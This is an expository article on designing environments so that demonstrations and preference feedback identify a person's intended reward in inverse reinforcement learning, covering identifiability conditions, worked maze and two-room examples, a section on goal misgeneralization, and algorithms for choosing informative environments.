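# Designing environments so that demonstrations and feedback reveal the intended reward

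## Why behaviour in one environment leaves the reward open

In reward learning, a machine learning system infers what a person wants from that person's behaviour or feedback, instead of following an objective that a programmer wrote in advance. The best-known form, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), looks for the goal that would explain recorded behaviour. Researchers have applied IRL to driving because even a cooperative driver may find it very hard to describe her own incentives. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also mention uses outside engineering, such as helping a psychologist learn what motivates a mouse or a marketer learn what visitors to a website would value.

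Behaviour usually fits more than one goal. A mouse that runs to the same corner every morning may want the cheese that lies there, or it may like the corner. Watching it on more mornings will not show which, but moving the cheese might. Environment design for reward learning does this systematically. The experimenter chooses or builds situations in which the candidate goals lead to different behaviour, and can then tell them apart from the next observation.

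### Environments, rewards and evidence

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. An environment consists of the states the agent can be in, the actions it can take, and the dynamics, which give the probability of each next state for every state and action. A reward function assigns a number to each state. An environment and a reward function together make up a Markov decision process, or MDP. Amin and Singh use the word "environment" for an MDP without its reward function, which helps keep what the world allows separate from what the person wants.

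A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected total reward. Later rewards usually count for less in this total, because each is multiplied by a discount factor between 0 and 1 for every step of delay. Ordinary reinforcement learning takes an environment and a reward and finds a policy, whereas inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) takes an environment and a policy (or a few samples of one) and infers the reward.

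People give several kinds of evidence about the intended reward, which is the reward that captures what they want. A demonstration is a sequence of states and actions that a person, or an expert policy standing in for one, produces while doing the task. In a preference query, a person sees two behaviours and says which is better. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Christiano and colleagues (2017) used such queries to compare short segments of an agent's behaviour, and tried to ask as few as possible.

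*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats even a hand-written reward function as only evidence of the intended reward. In its example, an imaginary engineer, Alice, writes a reward for a robot that will cross grass and dirt. She never thinks of lava, and her test grounds contain none. A reward that penalises lava would have produced the same behaviour there as the one she wrote, so the robot should treat the two as equally likely. Alice's reward is a proxy reward, which agrees with the intended one in the environments seen so far but can differ elsewhere.

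Stuart Russell's 1998 definition of IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir (2007) quote in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, includes measurements of behaviour "in a variety of circumstances". But Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) note in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that most existing work inferred the reward from data gathered in one fixed environment.

### A coin at the exit

Suppose a maze has a single coin, which always lies on the exit square. A person walks the maze many times and ends on that square every time. Two candidate rewards explain every walk perfectly: R1, which gives 1 for reaching the coin, and R2, which gives 1 for reaching the exit.

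Several rewards typically fit a data source even in the limit of infinite data, as Skalse and Abate (2024) stress in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) make the same point about perfect information on optimal behaviour in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. Skalse and Abate add that a learner often doesn't need to single out one reward, because all the plausible ones may lead to the same outcome. In this maze, a robot that confuses R1 with R2 still walks to the right square every time, as long as nobody moves the coin.

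One old response is to break the tie with a rule. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) used the term degeneracy for the problem that a large set of rewards makes the observed policy optimal, and they suggested picking the reward that most sharply separates that policy from worse ones. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) uses a similar tie-break, selecting the reward with the widest gap in return between the demonstrators and a baseline policy known, or assumed, to be much worse. Such a rule excludes the constant reward, which is the same everywhere and so makes any behaviour optimal. But it cannot choose between R1 and R2 in the coin example, because they give the same return on every possible run in the original maze and so produce the same gaps.

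Suppose the coin is moved into a side passage, as far from the start as the exit is, and the run ends at whichever of the two the person reaches first. Someone who wants the coin turns into the passage, and someone who wants the exit walks on. One run is enough to tell the two candidate rewards apart, provided the person makes no mistake.

Whether the altered maze reveals the intended reward depends on the details of the change. If the run continued after the first item, a person could collect both, and we still couldn't tell which one they wanted. If the coin were in the only corridor to the exit, every run would end at the coin whatever the person wanted. The example also assumes that the rewards attach to the coin and the exit themselves, not to squares of the grid; otherwise it would make no sense to ask what reward R1 gives in the altered maze.

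When the reward does sit on particular squares, a designer can move the walls instead. Amin and Singh draw a grid in which an agent always takes the shortest path to a square x. Only x may have a reward, or another square, y, may have a small one too, with the agent passing through y whenever that adds no steps. The agent's behaviour after the walls are moved shows that y does have a reward. In a further layout, the agent prefers y when x is 11 or more steps away and y is 4 or fewer, which gives some information about their relative value. In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024) describe a maze with three goal squares, where the expert always walks to the nearest. A learner that watches the expert in only one layout sees only one of the goals, however many times it watches.

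The same refinement works in the coin maze. Suppose a third candidate, R3, pays 1 for the coin and 0.6 for the exit. When the coin and the exit are equally far away, a run to the coin rules out R2 but fits both R1 and R3. Placing the coin 11 steps away and the exit 4 steps away separates the two. With a discount factor of 0.9, the coin is then worth 0.9¹¹, about 0.31, under R3, and the exit is worth 0.6 × 0.9⁴, about 0.39. A person with R3 therefore heads for the exit, while a person with R1 still goes to the coin. Whether an environment is informative depends on which candidates remain.

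### How much one choice should count

People do make mistakes, so a learner needs a rule for how far to trust a single run. The usual one is the Boltzmann-rational model of a person, who chooses better options with exponentially higher probability. If the person picks an option c from a set of options C, and R(c) is the reward of the behaviour that c leads to, then

$$P(c \mid R) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, R(c))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\beta\, R(c'))}$$

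This is the softmax formula. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the person chooses the best option: at β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the best option becomes nearly certain. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) justifies the exponential form as the least committal (maximum-entropy) distribution for a person who settles for a reward that is on average within some margin of the best. A wider margin corresponds to a lower β. When the options are single actions in the middle of a run, the same formula applies with R(c) replaced by the Q-value, which is the expected total discounted reward from taking that action and acting optimally afterwards.

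Bayes' rule turns the model round. The probability of a reward given the choice is proportional to the probability of the choice given the reward, times the prior, the probability that the learner gave the reward beforehand:

$$P(R \mid c) \propto P(c \mid R)\, P(R)$$

The result is the posterior, the learner's probabilities over candidate rewards after seeing the evidence. For the maze, we return to R1 and R2 alone, with equal priors of 0.50 and β = 2. We ignore discounting and treat a run as one choice between two destinations. The item the person wants is worth 1 and the other 0, so the person picks the one they want with probability e² / (e² + 1) = 7.39 / 8.39, or 0.88.

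| What the learner sees | Probability under R1 | Probability under R2 | Belief in R1 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin on the exit, any number of runs | same as under R2 | same as under R1 | 0.50 |
| Coin moved, one run to the coin | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Coin moved, one run to the exit | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Coin moved, two runs to the coin | 0.78 | 0.01 | 0.98 |

Every run to the coin multiplies the odds on R1 by 7.39, and every run to the exit divides them by the same factor. The speed of learning depends heavily on β. One run to the coin would raise the belief in R1 to only 0.73 with β = 1, but to 0.99 with β = 5. In the original maze β makes no difference, because the observed run is equally probable under both candidates. Even after a thousand runs, the learner's belief would still equal its prior. Ramachandran and Amir propose some sensible priors, including one for problems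 where most states carry negligible reward, but that prior favours neither candidate here because R1 and R2 are equally sparse.

Jeon and colleagues use the formula for both demonstrations and preference queries. For a query, the set C contains the two behaviours on offer; for a demonstration, it implicitly contains every behaviour the person could have shown. Queries can suffer from the coin problem too. In one of their illustrations, a person compares two paths across a room to the same goal, one over a rug and one around it. The learner can use the answer to learn about the rug, but not about the goal, because both paths reach it.

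Evidence from several environments combines by multiplication. Kleine Buening and colleagues write the posterior after k demonstrations, with τᵢ for the run observed under dynamics Tᵢ, as

$$P(R \mid \tau_1, T_1, \ldots, \tau_k, T_k) \propto P(R) \prod_{i=1}^{k} P(\tau_i \mid R, T_i)$$

The approach relies on the assumption that the person wants the same thing in every maze, so the reward, unlike the dynamics, has no index for the maze.

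### When a trained agent has the wrong goal

A closely related problem arises even when the learner does not have to infer what a person wants. Suppose the designers want the agent to get the coin, write R1 correctly, and train the agent by reinforcement learning in mazes where the coin lies at the exit. An agent that heads for exits earns full reward throughout training. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) defines nearly the same pair of rewards for the video game CoinRun. One gives 1 for first getting the coin, and the other gives 1 for first reaching the right-hand end of the level, where the coin always lay in training.

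The resulting failure is called goal misgeneralization, in which an agent trained with a correct reward competently pursues a different goal in new situations. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call the training reward the intended objective and the one that the agent appears to optimise the behavioural objective. They also draw the parallel with IRL, citing Amin and Singh, and give two necessary conditions for the failure. Training must be diverse enough for the agent to learn robust skills, and some proxy must correlate with the intended reward during training but stop correlating with it later. Under their formal definition, a policy shows goal misgeneralization if it earns low reward in the new environment and its behaviour there is more probable, on average, under a model of goal-directed agents than under a model of unoptimised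 policies.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, extend the definition beyond reinforcement learning and add that the system must be capable of the intended task in the new setting. Their running example is an agent that has to visit coloured spheres in the right order and learned to do so alongside a partner bot that knew the order. When paired with a bot that visits the spheres in the wrong order, the agent follows it skilfully and is penalised repeatedly, which is goal misgeneralization. When the agent's view is turned upside down instead, it gets stuck near the top of the map, which is a failure of capability and loses less reward. The word "goal" in this definition describes behaviour, so the system need not represent a goal internally or have any desire to reach it.

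In both reward inference and goal misgeneralization, the evidence from one set of environments fits several rewards that disagree elsewhere. But a Bayesian learner can assign R1 and R2 a probability of 0.50 each and then seek evidence that distinguishes them. Training an agent in the usual way yields one policy and no record of the alternatives. Shah and colleagues attribute the outcome to the model's inductive biases (its leaning towards some solutions over others) and to chance, such as the random starting values of its parameters. Moving the coin makes sense in both cases, though it changes what the learner believes about a person in reward inference and which policies earn full reward in training.

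### The loop and what it needs

Kleine Buening and colleagues describe reward inference as a loop with a fixed number of rounds. In each round, the learner chooses an environment, observes the person acting in it, and updates its estimate of the reward from everything seen so far. The learner then uses the new estimate to choose the next environment. Preference queries fit the same loop, except that the learner chooses a pair of behaviours for the person to compare instead of an environment to act in.

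A designer needs a family of environments, defined in practice by a list of what can be changed. In the coin maze, the designer can move the coin. For a driver, Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that the car, location or time of day might change. The designer also needs a set of candidate rewards, which could be just two, as in the maze, or every way of assigning a number to each state. If the intended reward is missing from the set, no environment will recover it. For example, if the set has no reward for better lighting, someone who turns into the side passage because it is better lit will look like someone who wants the coin.

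The learner also needs a way to compute good behaviour under each candidate reward. Before anyone walks the new maze, it has to predict where a person with R1 would go and where a person with R2 would go. This is trivial in a small maze, but in general it requires solving a planning problem for every candidate in every environment under consideration. Ramachandran and Amir treat the calculation as computationally demanding even for one candidate in one environment. Finally, the learner needs a model of the human, such as the Boltzmann formula with some value of β, to convert an observed choice into a change of belief.

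The methods differ most in how they choose environments. The simplest option is domain randomisation, which draws them at random. It can be practical for training an agent, since simulated practice is easy to repeat and one wasted maze matters little. Demonstrations take a person's time, and Kleine Buening and colleagues plan for only a few rounds, which leaves little room for uninformative mazes, such as those with the coin in the only corridor.

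## What several environments can identify and one cannot

Moving the coin in the maze ruled out one candidate reward. Researchers have since worked out which differences between rewards a set of environments can reveal when demonstrations are unlimited, and which stay hidden.

### Each experiment cuts down the candidates

The starting point is a test that Ng and Russell gave in 2000 for whether a reward makes an observed policy optimal. Write the rewards of all states as a vector R. Let T_a be the matrix of transition probabilities when the person takes action a everywhere, and T_π the matrix when she follows the policy π. Then π is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

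$$(T_\pi - T_a)(I - \gamma T_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0$$

The vector (I − γT_π)⁻¹R lists the value of each state, which is the total discounted reward that a person following π collects from there. Multiplying it by T_π gives the expected value of her next state if she follows the policy, and multiplying it by T_a gives the expected value if she takes action a for one step instead. The test therefore checks that no one-step deviation leads to a higher expected value. Once we know the policy and the dynamics, everything in front of R is a fixed matrix, so the test is a list of linear inequalities in R.

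Each inequality limits the candidates to one side of a flat boundary in the space of rewards. Amin and Singh also bound every reward above and below, so the rewards consistent with one experiment form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces. Each further environment adds inequalities that define another polytope, and the remaining candidates lie in all of them.

In the coin maze, where only the coin and the exit carry reward, we can draw this with the coin's reward on one axis and the exit's on the other. A run to the coin when the two are equally far away means that the coin is worth at least as much as the exit. A run to the exit when the coin is 11 steps away and the exit is 4 means that the exit is worth at least 0.9⁷, or about 0.48, times as much as the coin. The two runs leave a wedge in which the exit is worth between 0.48 and 1 times as much as the coin. R3, with a ratio of 0.6,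 lies inside the wedge, while R1 and R2 lie outside.

More layouts would narrow the wedge, but it would always include the tip, where both rewards are zero, because a constant reward fits any behaviour. More layouts also couldn't distinguish a coin worth 1 and an exit worth 0.6 from a coin worth 10 and an exit worth 6. Amin and Singh call this ambiguity representational unidentifiability. It covers changes of scale and, in tasks that never end, adding a constant to every state's reward, since the person collects that constant wherever she goes. They consider it harmless and remove it by convention, subtracting the lowest reward and dividing by the range, so that (1, 2, 3, 4) becomes (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1). Two rewards lead to the same optimal behaviour in every possible environment exactly when their standardised versions are the same.

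The remaining ambiguity is experimental unidentifiability, in which two rewards with different standardised versions both fit the evidence. For any such pair, some environment would distinguish the two rewards, but the designer may be unable to build it.

### What one environment leaves open

An expert who always takes the best action shows which action is best but not by how much. Cao and colleagues therefore study an expert who maximises her reward plus λ times the entropy of her choices, a measure of how evenly she spreads them over the actions. Her policy is the Boltzmann-rational one with β = 1/λ, except that the Q-values also count the entropy she will collect later. She takes every action some of the time, and the frequencies show how strong her preferences are. If r(s,a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and V(s) is the value of state s, her policy satisfies

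$$\lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') - V(s)$$

Solving for the reward gives

$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s')$$

Demonstrations supply the first term on the right but give no direct information about V. Cao and colleagues prove that V could be anything. For any choice of one number per state, the formula returns a reward that makes the observed policy optimal and has those numbers as its values. Counting unknowns leads to the same conclusion. With n states and k actions there are nk rewards to find, but the action frequencies in each state must add up to 1, so the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, leaving n degrees of freedom, one per state.

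Two rewards that fit the same policy therefore differ by φ(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a) φ(s′) for some function φ of the state. This kind of change, known as potential shaping, alters the timing of the reward but not the value of each plan relative to the others.

Suppose a person is in a building with two rooms, A and B, and has two buttons, "stay" and "switch", with γ = 0.9 and λ = 1. She gets a reward of 1 for every step she spends in B. A second person doesn't care about either room but gets 0.9 whenever she presses the button that normally leads to B, which is "switch" in room A and "stay" in room B. The two rewards differ by potential shaping, with φ equal to −1 in B and 0 in A. Both people press the button for B 71% of the time, so no number of demonstrations in this building can distinguish their rewards.

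The confusion is possible because the reward depends only on the state and the action. If the second person's reward also depended on the next state, so that she was paid on arrival in B, it would be potential shaping, which preserves the optimal policy under any dynamics. No new building could then distinguish her from the first person, and nobody planning her behaviour would need to tell them apart.

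### Adding a second environment

Suppose the same person, with the same reward, also acts in an environment with different dynamics or a different discount factor. Setting the two environments' formulas for r(s,a) equal eliminates the reward and leaves linear equations in the two unknown value functions, one for each state-action pair. If these equations determine the value functions up to a constant, they also determine the reward up to a constant.

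Cao and colleagues stated when this happens, but in a form that is hard to check. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into an equivalent condition on the rank of a matrix, which is the number of its columns that are linearly independent. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if

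$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I - \gamma_1 T^1_{a_1} & I - \gamma_2 T^2_{a_1} \\ \vdots & \vdots \\ I - \gamma_1 T^1_{a_k} & I - \gamma_2 T^2_{a_k} \end{pmatrix} = 2n - 1$$

Here T¹ and T² are the two dynamics, and each action contributes one row of blocks. The matrix has 2n columns, but its rank cannot reach 2n, because a constant added to the reward leaves behaviour unchanged in both environments. With two rooms, the condition requires a rank of 3.

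We can test two changes to the building. In one, we lock the door between the rooms, so the buttons still click but no longer move the person. In the other, a random draw puts her in B with probability 0.75 at every step, whatever she presses. The table gives the share of presses on the button that normally leads to B, for three candidate rewards.

| Candidate reward | Door works | Door locked | Room drawn at random |
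|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for being in B | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 for pressing the button for B | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 1 for being in A | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The working door and the locked door together give a rank of 3, so the reward is identifiable up to a constant. When the door is locked, pressing can only bring an immediate reward, so the person's choices show her preferences about pressing. Once those are known, her choices with the working door show her preferences about the rooms. This separates immediate rewards from future ones, which Cao and colleagues describe as the basic difficulty of IRL.

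The locked door and the random draw together give a rank of only 2. Nobody ever changes rooms in the first building, and the room is redrawn at every step in the second, but the choice of button has no effect on where the person ends up in either building. Someone who likes A and someone who likes B therefore press at random in both, and the pair of environments cannot separate them. A designer has to vary what the person can control, because environments that differ only in other ways may add nothing.

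Rolland and colleagues show that changing only the discount factor can also identify the reward up to a constant, exactly when the differences between the actions' transition matrices, stacked together, have rank n − 1. The two-room building meets this condition when the door works but not when it is locked. If we know in advance that the reward depends only on the state, the same condition determines whether a single expert in a single environment is enough. With that knowledge, we wouldn't need a second experiment in the two-room building to rule out the woman who likes pressing buttons.

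### When no number of environments is enough

Pairs of environments without much structure tend to pass the test. Rolland and colleagues generated 100 pairs at random, each with 18 states and 5 actions, and every pair reached the required rank of 35. Two versions of a 100-cell grid also passed as a pair. A random move replaced the chosen one 40% of the time in one version and 20% of the time in the other.

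The condition fails whenever the state includes something that the person cannot influence and that changes independently of everything else, such as the weather. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward then stays unidentifiable no matter how many experts we observe, even if the weather follows different patterns in different environments. A person may love sunshine, but their actions cannot reveal this because no action affects the weather.

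This ambiguity is often harmless, as it was between R1 and R2 in the original maze, because the same policy is optimal for all the remaining candidate rewards. Rolland and colleagues give an exact condition, again in terms of ranks, for when this is true in a particular new environment. The condition holds when watching an expert there would not narrow the candidates further. They tested it on a 400-state grid with a wind that pushes the agent. Demonstrations under four different wind patterns did not identify the reward, and adding more patterns gave the learner no further information. Yet a policy trained on the recovered reward was optimal under a new wind pattern.

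The same result held in a standard model of a firm that invests under random shocks to its productivity. Two versions of the model gave a rank of 552, below the 799 needed for identification, but the recovered reward still predicted the firm's behaviour under much larger shocks. Adding the assumption that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities (sales, existing capital and new investment) removed the ambiguity completely.

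### From a yes or no to an angle

Satisfying the rank condition is not always enough in practice, because an environment can satisfy it only barely. Cao and colleagues warned that when the equations are nearly degenerate, small errors in the estimated policy cause large errors in the reward. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows how severe this problem can be.

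Their example starts from two environments of the random-draw kind. The next room is A with probability 0.75 in one and 0.25 in the other, whatever the person does. They then change the second environment so that one of the actions available in A raises the chance of staying there by a small amount δ. The rank condition holds for any δ above zero. But if she wants to be in B, the opposite reward fits her behaviour perfectly in the first environment and almost perfectly in the second, with an error that shrinks along with δ. A learner with a finite number of demonstrations could easily infer this opposite reward. In a third environment that gave the agent real control, a policy optimised for the opposite reward lost about 4.81. A reward of 1 at every step adds up to 10 at the discount factor they used.

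Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no rank condition with a measurement. The reward changes that are undetectable in one environment are its potential-shaping changes, and they form a linear subspace. Two such subspaces, one from each environment, can be compared by their principal angles, which extend the angle between two lines to higher dimensions. The smallest principal angle is always zero because both subspaces contain the constant rewards. The second smallest, θ, is positive exactly when the rank condition holds.

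With two rooms, each subspace is a line once we ignore constants, and θ is the angle between the two lines. The angle is 42 degrees for the working door and the locked door. For the pair with slight control, it is about 0.4 degrees when δ is 0.01.

The angle matters because of what finite data do. They blur each line into a strip, since any reward close to the line fits the demonstrations about equally well. Two strips that cross at a wide angle overlap in a small patch around the true reward. At a narrow angle they overlap in a long thin diamond, and its far corners are rewards that fit both sets of demonstrations and are badly wrong. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour turn this picture into a guarantee. Suppose both experts are within ε̂ of optimal under the learned reward. Then a policy optimised for that reward loses at most

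$$\varepsilon = \frac{\hat\varepsilon}{c\,\sin^2(\theta/2)}$$

in any environment with the same states and actions, where the constant c depends on the form of regularisation and on the problem. With c held equal, the bound for the pair at 0.4 degrees is more than 12,000 times as large as for the pair at 42 degrees.

In the experiment, two experts crossed a windy grid, one with a north wind and one with an east wind. Stronger winds made the angle larger, and the recovered reward then transferred better to a south wind and to a grid with no wind and reassigned controls. This fits the theory, but the smallest data set held 1,000 demonstrations from each expert, far more than a person would normally give. The guarantee is also loose because, with the usual entropy term, c can shrink exponentially as the person looks further ahead. The angle is more useful for ranking pairs of environments than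 for predicting the loss.

A reward learned in a single environment also comes with a guarantee, but only for transfer to similar dynamics. The largest principal angle between the training environment and the environment of use limits the loss, so that angle should be small, whereas the angle between two training environments should be large.

### What the results assume

The exact results assume that the designer knows the dynamics of every environment. In practice she often has to estimate them, and a tiny error can make a rank-deficient matrix appear to have full rank. Rolland and colleagues give a safety margin that compares the error in the estimated dynamics with how far the estimated matrix is from losing rank. The person must also know the dynamics, since someone who has not noticed that the door is locked will press "switch" for the wrong reason.

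The results also assume that we know the expert's policy. We can estimate it by counting how often she takes each action in each state, but the estimate becomes exact only if she visits every state again and again. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour drop this assumption, though their proofs still require the expert to choose every action with nonzero probability. They expect similar guarantees to be difficult to prove for an expert who always takes the best action, unless something else restricts the reward.

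Behaviour depends only on the ratio of the reward to λ, so knowing λ fixes the scale of the reward, which Amin and Singh had to leave open. If an unfamiliar building makes a person more careless, λ changes between environments, and anyone who solves the equations with a constant λ will wrongly attribute the change in her behaviour to what she wants.

Finally, as with the Bayesian posterior, the reward must be the same in every environment. The locked door helps only if she likes pressing the button exactly as much when it no longer works.

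### Acting on the ambiguity that remains

A designer can rarely use every environment. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) describes what a limited set can achieve, and its method also chooses which environments to use. Each environment reveals the reward along certain directions, and the set reveals it along combinations of those directions. The rest of the reward stays unknown, either because of potential shaping or because the person can never reach the relevant states, so the learner has to act on a set of candidate rewards.

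When several rewards fit the data, a learner can choose a policy in three broad ways, which *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) calls best-case, worst-case and average-case. A best-case method picks any reward that fits and plans as if it were the true one, as many popular algorithms do. A worst-case method picks the policy whose largest possible loss over all the candidate rewards is smallest. An average-case method minimises the expected loss over the candidates. Because a policy's expected return is linear in the reward, its average return over the candidates equals its return under their average. The learner can therefore compute that average, called the centroid, and plan for it alone.

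The average depends on how we weight the candidate rewards. Lazzati and Metelli show that giving every reward between −1 and 1 the same weight favours some policies before any demonstration, because some policies are optimal for a larger share of those rewards. They propose weights that make every policy equally likely at the outset, and derive formulas for the resulting centroid.

For the worst case, Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, also measure how much the ambiguity could cost. If x is what the learner must choose, 𝓡 is the set of candidates, and L(r, x) is the loss from choosing x when r is the intended reward, the learner should pick the x that attains

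$$\min_{x}\ \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}}\ L(r, x)$$

This minimum is called the uninformativeness of the evidence for the task. In a small simulation, Alice values a ball at 0.7, a square at 0.1 and a triangle at 0.2, and the learner has to estimate how much she prefers one driving policy to another. The true answer is 0.39. After six pieces of feedback (one demonstration and five comparisons), the candidates still allow any value from −0.62 to 1.02. The robust answer is the midpoint, 0.2, which can be off by at most 0.82, half the 1.64 possible if the learner picks a candidate arbitrarily. But the range includes zero, so the learner still cannot tell which policy Alice prefers.

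The two-room building has the same limit. Suppose we have watched the person only behind the locked door and under the random draw, and a robot must now act for her with the door working. Suppose also that there are only two candidate rewards, one that gives 1 for being in A and another that gives 1 for being in B. If the robot picks one at random, it will be either right or completely wrong. If it averages the two, both rooms give the same reward, so it has no reason to prefer either. Under the worst-case rule, it splits its time evenly and loses about half the attainable reward whichever room she likes. A few demonstrations with the door unlocked would show which room she prefers, and the designer can use the uninformativeness to judge how much they could help.

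## Finding the reward when any environment may be built

The rank condition and the angle measure how informative a given set of environments is, but a designer still has to choose which ones to build. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh first considered a learner that can build any environment and worked out how few demonstrations it needs.

They consider an agent that acts for the same person in one task after another. Over a working day the person gets coffee, drives to work and talks to colleagues. Each task has its own goal, but she cares about her health, her money and the law in all of them. She therefore maximises θ + R, where the task reward R is known and changes from task to task, and the intrinsic reward θ is hidden and stays the same. For a self-driving car, R might reward a completed parallel park, and θ would penalise boxing in the neighbouring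 cars.

### A binary search on every state

The construction uses a single environment and varies only the task reward R. One state, the reference state, has a reward of zero by convention. In every other state, one action keeps the person where she is, and the other moves her to the reference state, where she remains. Her choice in state s therefore depends only on whether θ(s) + R(s) is above zero. If she stays, θ(s) is at least −R(s), and if she leaves, it is at most −R(s).

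R(s) acts as a penalty or bonus for being in the state. The learner sets it so that the threshold falls in the middle of the values still possible, and each demonstration then halves the range. Here is the search for a hidden value of 0.37 when the learner starts out knowing only that it lies between −1 and 1.

| Test | R(s) | θ(s) + R(s) | Choice | Range left for θ(s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.37 | stay | 0 to 1 |
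| 2 | −0.5 | −0.13 | leave | 0 to 0.5 |
| 3 | −0.25 | 0.12 | stay | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 4 | −0.375 | −0.005 | leave | 0.25 to 0.375 |
| 5 | −0.3125 | 0.058 | stay | 0.3125 to 0.375 |
| 6 | −0.344 | 0.026 | stay | 0.344 to 0.375 |
| 7 | −0.359 | 0.011 | stay | 0.359 to 0.375 |

The midpoint of the last range is 0.367, and every value in that range is within 0.008 of it. After n tests the error is at most 2⁻ⁿ, so reducing it to ε takes about log₂(1/ε) tests. An error of 0.01 takes 7 tests, and an error of 0.001 takes 10.

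This formula does not include the number of states because the learner searches all the states in parallel, with a separate fee for each. A demonstration here means the person's state-occupancy vector, the share of (discounted) time she spends in each state when she is equally likely to start in any state except the reference. An occupancy of zero means she leaves that state at once. The learner therefore gets the answer to one question about every state from each demonstration, so seven demonstrations are enough for a hundred states or a million.

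If every estimate is within 0.01 of the true reward, a policy optimal for the estimates loses at most 0.02 per step on average in any environment with the same states. The known fee also determines the scale of the reward, which behaviour alone cannot do. For example, when the fee is 2, someone who values a coin at 1 gives it up, but someone who values it at 10 does not.

### Using only the dynamics

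Often the designer cannot offer a fee. Amin and Singh had already solved this case in 2016 by changing only the dynamics and using the states themselves as the basis for comparison.

The method begins with a knockout tournament to find the best state. The learner pairs up the states, and in each pair the person can stay or move to the other state. She likes the state she chooses at least as much as the other. Each experiment covers all the pairs and eliminates half the remaining states, so 100 states take 7 experiments. A similar tournament finds the worst state.

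The learner then offers the person a gamble in every other state. She can stay, or take an action that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α, with no way out of either. The learner runs a binary search on α to find the point where she is indifferent. If the worst state is worth −1 and the best 1, a person in a state worth 0.37 accepts the gamble as long as α is below 0.315. On the standardised scale from 0 to 1, her reward for that state is 1 − 0.315 = 0.685. Economists have long elicited preferences in similar ways, but they usually ask questions, whereas this learner only watches behaviour.

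The total is O(log(d/ε)) experiments for d states. It grows with the number of states because of the tournaments, but slowly. For an error of 0.01, the gambles take 6 experiments regardless of the number of states, so the total is about 20 for 100 states and about 46 for a million.

### Choosing from a fixed list

Amin and Singh considered it unrealistic for a learner to influence a person's environment arbitrarily. In their restricted setting, the learner has a fixed list of environments and a budget for trying some of them. They measure progress by how much the experiments reduce the volume of the polytope of rewards consistent with the observed behavior.

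Their rule is greedy. For each environment on the list, the learner computes how much volume the experiment would remove under the least informative behaviour the person could show. It then picks the environment where this guaranteed amount is largest, observes the person in it and repeats.

The greedy rule works here because information has diminishing returns. It could fail badly if experiments were useful only in combination. Suppose a maze would rule out a fifth of the candidate rewards if the person walked it first. If she walks it tenth, it can rule out only the part of that fifth that survived the other nine, so waiting never makes an observation more valuable. This property is called submodularity. Let OPT be the volume that the best possible strategy is sure to remove with n experiments. Submodularity implies that as long as the greedy learner is short of OPT, some environment on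 the list is sure to close at least 1/n of the gap. Each experiment therefore leaves at most 1 − 1/n of the previous gap, and n ln(OPT/ε) experiments bring it down to ε. If the best strategy uses 5 mazes, the greedy learner gets within 1% of OPT with about 23.

Volume is an imperfect measure because a long, thin region can have little volume and still contain very different rewards. The learner also can't calculate the greedy choice exactly, so it has to approximate it by sampling.

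Amin and Singh tested the rule in a simulation they describe as inspired by behavioural psychology. The agent, which they compare to a mouse in a cage, moved around a 10 × 10 grid with a reward of 10 on one square, 1 on five others and 0 elsewhere. The experimenter could add or remove walls and saw the agent's optimal action in every square. At each step the greedy learner compared only 10 randomly generated mazes, using 1,000 reward functions sampled from those still possible.

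| Method | Mazes observed | Largest error on any square |
|---|---|---|
| Best result from a single maze | 1 | above 5 |
| Best random selection | 25 | 0.97 |
| Greedy selection | 16 | 0.97 |
| Greedy selection | 25 | 0.27 |

The figures for repeated experiments are averages over 20 simulations. An error of 0.97 is almost as large as the smaller reward, so a learner could mistake a square worth 1 for an empty one, which could not happen with an error of 0.27. Random selection also seemed to stop improving, possibly because typical random mazes provided no further information. The comparison favours choosing mazes carefully, though only for an agent that never makes a mistake and whose whole policy is visible.

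### When the tasks come from outside

An agent at work usually can't choose its tasks. Amin, Jiang and Singh also study this case, where tasks may arrive in the worst possible order. The agent proposes a policy for each task. If the policy falls short of the best by no more than ε, the person is satisfied and the agent learns nothing. Otherwise the policy counts as a mistake, and the person demonstrates what she would have done. The aim is now to limit the number of mistakes.

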